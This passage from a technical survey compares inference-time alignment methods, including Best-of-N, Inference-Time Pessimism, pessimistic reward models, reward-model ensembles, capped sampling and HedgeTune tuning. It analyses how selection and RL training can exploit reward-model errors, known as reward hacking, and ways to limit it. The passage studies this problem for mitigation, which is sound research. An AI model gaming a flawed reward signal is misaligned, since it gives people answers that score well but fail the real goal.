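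That drawback could be serious at the recommended settings. With a beta of 4, a response that is one standard deviation less familiar than another must score four standard deviations higher to beat it. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 512 is about three standard deviations above the average. An excellent answer with that score would still lose to one with an average score if it were more than about three-quarters of a standard deviation less familiar. An unusual but correct proof could easily lose this way, while a wrong answer in a familiar style would get almost no penalty.

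### A guarantee in a simplified setting

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified model. Each response is a point drawn from a normal distribution in a high-dimensional space. The true reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates in a few relevant directions. The reward model weights these correctly but also weights irrelevant directions. The penalty measures how far a response extends in the irrelevant directions.

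Suppose the irrelevant part of the score varies as much as the true reward does. Best-of-N then obtains 1/√2, or 71%, of the true reward of the best response in the pool, whatever N is. The reward lost to caution stays below a constant that doesn't depend on N, while the best response's reward grows in proportion to √(log N), so the fraction lost approaches zero as N increases.

In this model, Best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows, so the theorem doesn't cover the decline that caution is meant to prevent. Caution's advantage may also appear only at a very large N. With a single irrelevant direction and the smallest beta that the theorem allows, the average true reward at 512 draws is about 2.9 standard deviations for caution and 2.2 for Best-of-N. If we add 99 irrelevant directions that the reward model ignores and that vary twice as much, Best-of-N still gets 2.2, but caution drops to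 about 1.5 because the penalty now mostly reflects harmless differences between responses. Caution then overtakes Best-of-N only at an astronomically large N.

The proof also assumes that the predictor trains only on responses with no irrelevant component, but in the experiments it trained on ordinary output from the base model, including its flaws. The proof further assumes a randomly initialised target network, which is the version that did poorly on GSM8K.

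### Building pessimism into the reward model

Another approach is to correct the reward model itself, so that a program can take its top score without a separate penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. They then fine-tune it to minimise

(average score of Best-of-N's choices − average score of reference responses) + weight · (error in predicting the human comparisons)

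At each step, the program runs Best-of-N with the current reward model and adjusts the model to lower the scores of the selected responses. The second term limits this, because lowering the scores of the kinds of responses people consistently preferred would make the reward model worse at predicting the comparisons.

The human comparisons therefore determine which responses keep their high scores. An unusual kind of response can keep its high score if the data support it, even if the base model rarely produces it. But if the data contain nothing similar, fine-tuning can lower the score of an excellent response as easily as that of a bad one. The theoretical guarantee has the same limit, since it ensures performance close to that of a Best-of-N policy only if the data cover that policy.

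Xu and colleagues tested the method, called PET, on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. They used a larger language model to judge how often the chosen summary was better than one written by a person.

| Draws (N) | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

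The pessimistic model did better than the ordinary one at every N, so the protection didn't reduce overall performance in this test. The ordinary model's results didn't decline as N grew, so the gain must come from better scores in general rather than from preventing a late decline. The gain was smallest at 128 draws.

Xu and colleagues also used both reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

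| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary scores failed badly, while training on the pessimistic scores gave the best result. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL penalties exclude good policies that are far from the starting model. The last row supports this, since that policy is both distant and good. However, its win rate is only 0.6 points higher than that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so these figures don't show that the excluded policies are much better. In direct comparisons, the distant policy's summaries beat those of all six alternatives, with win rates from 50.1% to 72.0%.

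Xu and colleagues do not report a comparison with Inference-Time Pessimism. They tried it with 64 draws and got a low win rate, but left it out because the original experiments used 8,192 draws.

### Ensembles of reward models

Before caution and PET, the usual way to find doubtful scores was to train several reward models and see where their scores differed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

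Suppose the five models give an unusual answer scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all give a typical answer 0.6. The unusual answer wins under the first rule because its average is 0.78, but loses under the second because its minimum is 0.3. We can't tell from the scores whether four models overrate the unusual answer, in which case using the minimum avoids a mistake, or one model underrates it, in which case using the minimum discards a good answer.

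Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the true reward. The true reward did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With correct labels, however, all three rules improved on a single reward model by up to about 30%. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out errors, which makes scores more accurate for good and bad responses alike. Coste and colleagues caution that the minimum is so conservative that it can reduce performance.

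Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. For example, all the models in an ensemble could reward overlong summaries or formulaic answers. Ensembles were more robust when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final training on human comparisons, but pretraining several models is expensive. They also found that using the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than using the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation.

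*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) makes the ensemble smaller by adding several small sets of parameters to one shared model. In its summarisation experiments, penalising disagreement within the ensemble improved the results, as measured by a stronger reward model. But the paper suggests that the penalty may limit exploration of unfamiliar outputs, "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality". A distance penalty has the same drawback.

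If five reward models all overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that much better, so disagreement between the models can't reveal the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't identify shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when training with a KL penalty, a large ensemble approaches the result of using the true reward if its members' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if they share errors.

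Shared errors also limit the value of adding more models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.8.

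They also compared selection rules on 120 GSM8K problems, using five reward models and 32 responses per problem from a very small language model. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct response. The plain average selected a correct response for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the variance-style penalty each did so for 10.8%, and the best single model for 7.5%. The differences between the ensemble rules are well within the noise. In this test, pessimism neither visibly helped nor hurt, and every rule failed on most of the problems that had a correct response because the reward models couldn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

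Recent work tries to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give a range for each score and checks the width of these ranges against held-out data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the score with a probability distribution and derives a single pessimistic reward from it. Both methods are meant for training, but a program could subtract the same kind of uncertainty from each response's score when choosing among sampled responses.

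It is not yet clear which estimate to use. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two methods that need only one model and finds none consistently best. The reward model's size and the base model it was built from mattered more than the method. The comparison measures how well the estimates match human preferences, but not whether they lead to better selections or how many good responses a penalty based on them would reject.

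## Is Best-of-N with a well-chosen N enough?

The simplest alternative to a pessimistic rule is ordinary Best-of-N, with N small enough to avoid reward hacking. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method can guarantee a much higher win rate. Finding the right N still requires labelled responses, and the right N may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Success and error as comparisons

In their main analysis, Sriraman and Block define the win rate as the chance that a method's response has a higher true reward than a random response from the base model, with ties counted as half. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error, ε_pw, which is the average disagreement between ranking by the model's score and ranking by true reward over random pairs of base-model responses. The disagreement for a pair is 1 if the two rankings are opposite, ½ if only one of them is a tie, and 0 if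 they agree.

This suits Best-of-N because the rule uses only the order of the scores. It also fits most reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses. Those choices never include a numerical true reward, so Sriraman and Block question whether one exists beyond the ranking.

A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. It can rank all responses correctly but score them on a completely wrong scale. And if 90% of responses are almost equally good, tiny random errors in their scores can scramble their order, which makes the pairwise error about 20% however small the squared error is.

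### What the theorem guarantees

Let p(y) be the comparison policy's probability of returning y and q(y) the base model's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of Best-of-N in win rate is at most

N · ε_pw + Σ max(0, p(y) − N · q(y))

Best-of-N returns any response at most N times as often as the base model does, so misordered pairs can affect it at most N times as much, which gives the term N·ε_pw. The sum measures how much of the comparison policy's output is too rare under the base model for N draws to imitate.

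Suppose the comparison policy returns only the best tenth of the base model's responses, so each of them is ten times as likely as under the base model. The sum is 0.5 at N = 5 and zero from N = 10 onwards. If the reward model misorders one pair in a thousand, the bound at N = 10 is 0.01. These figures omit a logarithmic factor, so the operator needs several times as many draws.

Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound. For any selection method, there is a problem on which its loss is at least a constant fraction of this expression's minimum over N. Even with a perfect reward model, some problems require about ten draws to keep up with a policy that makes responses ten times as likely. A well-tuned Best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, both in its win rate and in the number of draws.

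The guarantee can be weak even though it is optimal. If the reward model misorders one pair in ten, the bound in the example is 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is also of little use on right-or-wrong tasks. Two answers that are both correct or both wrong have the same true reward but usually get different scores, which counts as half an error. At least half of all random pairs are of this kind, so the pairwise error is at least about 25%, even if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. These errors don't reduce accuracy, but they make the bound useless unless the reward model gives nearly all correct answers one score and nearly all wrong answers another.

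Many evaluations compare responses with a stronger model's instead of the base model's. The theorem extends to this case, but N·ε_pw is multiplied by the largest ratio of the stronger model's probability for a response to the base model's. The guarantee is therefore very weak if the stronger model often gives responses that the base model almost never gives.

### A cap that stays fixed as N grows

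Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking when N is too large. The capped rule mentioned earlier is meant to prevent this. Sriraman and Block's version for a finite pool keeps the N/M highest-scoring responses, where M is the cap, rounding N/M up and breaking ties at random. It then returns one of these responses at random.

With M = 4 and 12 draws, the program keeps three responses and returns each a third of the time. With 1,200 draws, it keeps 300. In both cases, it returns any given response at most four times as often as the base model does. More draws only help it locate the top quarter more accurately.

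The regret bound therefore has M in place of N, plus a term of about 1/N. In the earlier three-answer example, with 100,000 draws, Best-of-N returns the correct answer only 0.7% of the time. With M = 20, the capped rule keeps the top 5,000 answers, about five of them overrated, and returns a correct one 99.9% of the time.

Like Inference-Time Pessimism, the rule comes from a penalised objective. The penalty is zero if the policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the base model does, and otherwise large enough to rule the policy out. The best policy under this penalty is the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its responses, ranked by score.

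The cap also limits how high the scores can go. If the program keeps k of its N responses, the win rate according to the reward model's own ranking is

1 − (k + 1) / (2 · (N + 1))

For M = 4, this is 84.6% with 12 draws and 87.5% with 1,200. Best-of-N reaches 87.5% with seven draws, but it can make an overrated response up to seven times as likely, compared with four times under the cap. In this example, the capped rule needs many more draws to cut that worst-case factor by less than half. M needs tuning, as N does. Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the standard choice unless an operator needs a guarantee that holds as N grows. They argue for the capped rule from theory and report no experiments.

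### Where the chi-squared rule loses

The chi-squared rule's win rate can be arbitrarily worse than the capped rule's. Sriraman and Block prove this with three kinds of answers, to which we can assign the following numbers.

| Answer | Share of base-model output | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two answers is bad, which happens about once in 500 pairs. The next table shows what each rule returns.

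| Rule | Common | Good | Bad | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped rule, M = 10, ample draws | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Best-of-N, 39 draws | 1.6% | 94.5% | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-N, 1,000 draws | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| Chi-squared, beta 0.1 | 80.2% | 18.7% | 1.1% | 54.0% |
| Chi-squared, beta 0.0109 | 0% | 90.8% | 9.2% | 86.3% |
| Chi-squared, beta 0.001 | 0% | 9.9% | 90.1% | 9.5% |

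A rule that always returned a good answer would win about 95% of the time. The capped rule falls 1 point short of that, and the chi-squared rule at its best beta falls almost 9 points short. Best-of-N performs best when N is about 39, and at that setting it also beats the chi-squared rule.

The chi-squared rule does badly because its weights depend on the size of the scores. At a beta of 0.0109, a bad answer has ten times the weight of a good one, while the capped rule gives them equal weight. As good answers' scores approach 0 and bad answers become rarer, the ratio between the two regrets grows without limit.

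Replacing each score with its quantile before applying the chi-squared rule removes most of the problem in this example. Good answers then score 0.95 and bad ones almost 1. At a beta of 0.05, the rule returns a bad answer only 1.1% of the time and wins 94.0% of comparisons. The weakness therefore comes from relying on the numerical scores, not from the chi-squared penalty itself.

### Why both optimality results can be true

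Huang and colleagues proved that Inference-Time Pessimism achieves the best possible guarantee and that Best-of-N does not. Their guarantee is about average true reward and depends on the reward model's squared error. In the example above, the reward model ranks almost all pairs correctly, but its root-mean-square error is 0.55, more than half the scale. With an error that large, the guarantee for the chi-squared rule is too weak to rule out any loss, so the example doesn't contradict it.

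When Best-of-N falls short in average reward, the problem typically involves rare responses with large errors. Sriraman and Block explain that such responses hardly affect the win rate, because it doesn't depend on how much better or worse a response is.

For example, suppose that 999 of a thousand base-model answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51, and the last has a true reward of 1. A method that always returns an answer with reward 0.51 wins 99.9% of comparisons. A method that always returns the exceptional answer wins 99.95%, although its true reward is almost twice as high. Win rate therefore barely rises when a method finds the rare excellent answer that a pessimistic rule might pass over. It also understates rare disasters, since a terrible response in one case out of a hundred lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, however much harm the response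 does.

Sriraman and Block prove a more general version of this. If true rewards have no upper limit, the loss in average reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero.

Win rate suits tasks where people can say which of two responses they prefer but not by how much, such as conversation or creative writing. Average reward is better when the reward has a meaningful unit, such as money saved or the severity of a medical error. On right-or-wrong tasks, the choice doesn't matter, because a 10-point difference in accuracy is always a 5-point difference in win rate.

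### Finding N with labelled responses

None of these theorems gives an operator the right N for a particular reward model. HedgeTune, the tuning procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, finds it from responses that have both a reward-model score and a true reward:

1. The program replaces each reward-model score with its quantile, u, between 0 and 1.
2. For a trial value of N, it averages r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) over the responses, where r(u) is the true reward. The sign of this average shows whether a slightly larger N would raise or lower the expected true reward.
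3. It adjusts N until the average is zero and rounds to a whole number.

The factor 1 + N·log u is positive for quantiles above e^(−1/N), which is 0.92 for N = 12. A small increase in N moves probability from responses below this quantile to those above it. At the peak, the gains and losses from this shift cancel.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), which rises up to the 92nd percentile of scores and then falls to zero at the highest score.

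| Draws (N) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

HedgeTune finds the peak at N = 12.5, and 12 and 13 draws are equally good.

The same procedure can tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of draws is random. It samples one response plus a random number of others, chosen from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the top-scoring response. Unlike N, μ doesn't have to be a whole number. Khalaf and colleagues designed the method to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. For the same average quantile, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007.

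Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on Best-of-N, except at very low N. Best-of-N with two draws raises the average quantile from 0.50 to 0.67 at a KL divergence of 0.193. Best-of-Poisson achieves the same increase at 0.173, with 2.4 draws on average. With ten draws, Best-of-N has a KL divergence of 1.403, and Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average quantile at 1.398. Best-of-Poisson is easier to adjust than Best-of-N, but it can still select overrated responses if μ is too large.

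HedgeTune can also choose beta for Soft Best-of-N at a fixed N. This is harder because the theorem that guarantees a single peak doesn't cover Soft Best-of-N, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimates are numerically unstable.

They tested the methods on reward models that they had not deliberately miscalibrated. They trained these small models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either all labels correct or 25% of them wrong, and repeated each setup with four random seeds. Scores from a larger reward model served as the true rewards for 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Reward hacking was worse with wrong labels and with fewer comparisons. For some reward models, drawing even a second response lowered true reward, so the best N was 1. Where true reward rose before falling, Soft Best-of-N with a tuned beta reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as N grew.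 The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate the gains.

In a few cases, true reward fell or stagnated at first and rose only at large N. HedgeTune could then select the worst N instead of the best, because it finds the point where the slope of true reward is zero, which is a minimum if reward falls and then recovers. An operator should therefore check the true reward on both sides of the selected N.

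### How much labelled data tuning takes

HedgeTune needs true rewards but not the base model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these rewards once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The quality of the chosen N then depends on how accurate those rewards are.

The number of labels must grow with N, because Best-of-N selects mostly from the top of the ranking. At N = 100, 5,000 labelled responses are only about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones, because most score too low to matter. An operator who labelled that many responses to every prompt could return the best one directly, so the labels are useful only if the result carries over to new prompts.

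Choosing the N with the highest estimated reward can go wrong when the estimates are noisy, because the chosen N may just have the luckiest estimate, much as Best-of-N may pick an overrated response. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows this on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B, a recent 4-billion-parameter model, and the weak OASST reward model. A single draw was most accurate, and always using 256 draws lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Two methods that picked the N with the highest estimated accuracy typically chose 32 or 64 draws. They lost about 0.8 points on average and did worse than a single draw in about three-quarters of the runs. A more cautious version of each typically kept N at 1, with average losses of 0 and 0.2 points.

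In a simulation where extra draws did help, the cautious versions gained nearly as much as the best N. The best N was 8, with a gain of 0.071. The cautious versions typically chose 4 and gained 0.062 and 0.067, while always using 256 draws led to a loss of 0.388.

The best setting can also depend on what counts as success. Best-of-N selection is now also used for robots, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests Soft Best-of-N with 75 candidate actions. No single beta was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

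### One N for different prompts

Even with perfect labels, a single N may not suit every prompt. Suppose half of the base model's answers to an easy question are correct, but only 1 in 1,000 of its answers to a hard question is. For both questions, 1 answer in 2,000 is wrong but scores higher than every correct answer, and all other wrong answers score lower than the correct ones.

| Rule | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
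|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 10 draws | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Best-of-N, 400 draws | 82% | 27% | 54% |
| Best-of-N, 1,100 draws | 58% | 39% | 48% |
| Best-of-N, best N for each question | 99% | 39% | 69% |
| Capped rule, M = 667, ample draws | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| First answer above a threshold | 99.9% | 67% | 83% |

The best N is about 10 for the easy question and 1,100 for the hard one. If both questions use the same N, about 400 gives the best average, but that average is 15 points lower than with a separate N for each. The capped rule with a single M does almost as well as Best-of-N tuned separately for each question, but it needs tens of thousands of draws to locate the top 1 in 667 reliably.

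Tuning on many prompts at once produces such a compromise. It can also cause problems for HedgeTune, because an average of single-peaked curves can have more than one peak.

In the last row of the table, the number of draws depends on the prompt. The program returns the first answer whose score exceeds a threshold, here set just below the score of a correct answer. This takes two draws on average for the easy question and 667 for the hard one. It beats even a separately tuned Best-of-N because, among answers that pass the threshold, overrated ones gain no advantage from their higher scores. But the threshold has to work for both questions. If it were slightly above the scores of the correct answers, the program would return only overrated ones.

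*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests such a stopping rule with a learned verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the rule beat a majority vote over any number of draws while using only about two draws on average. It also scored 6 to 13 points higher than a rule that returns the first sufficiently short solution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives another reason to vary N, since each extra draw takes time but adds less to the expected score than the one before.

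Hard prompts are the main danger for any method that keeps sampling until a response looks good. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses the chance that the top-scoring response seems acceptable but isn't. For a given number of good responses in the pool, this chance can only grow as N increases. Suppose a pool contains no good responses and each bad one has a 1% chance of scoring above the acceptance threshold. The chance that at least one passes is about 10% with ten draws and 63% with a hundred. An operator who sees only the scores can't easily tell this case from one where a rare correct answer has turned up.
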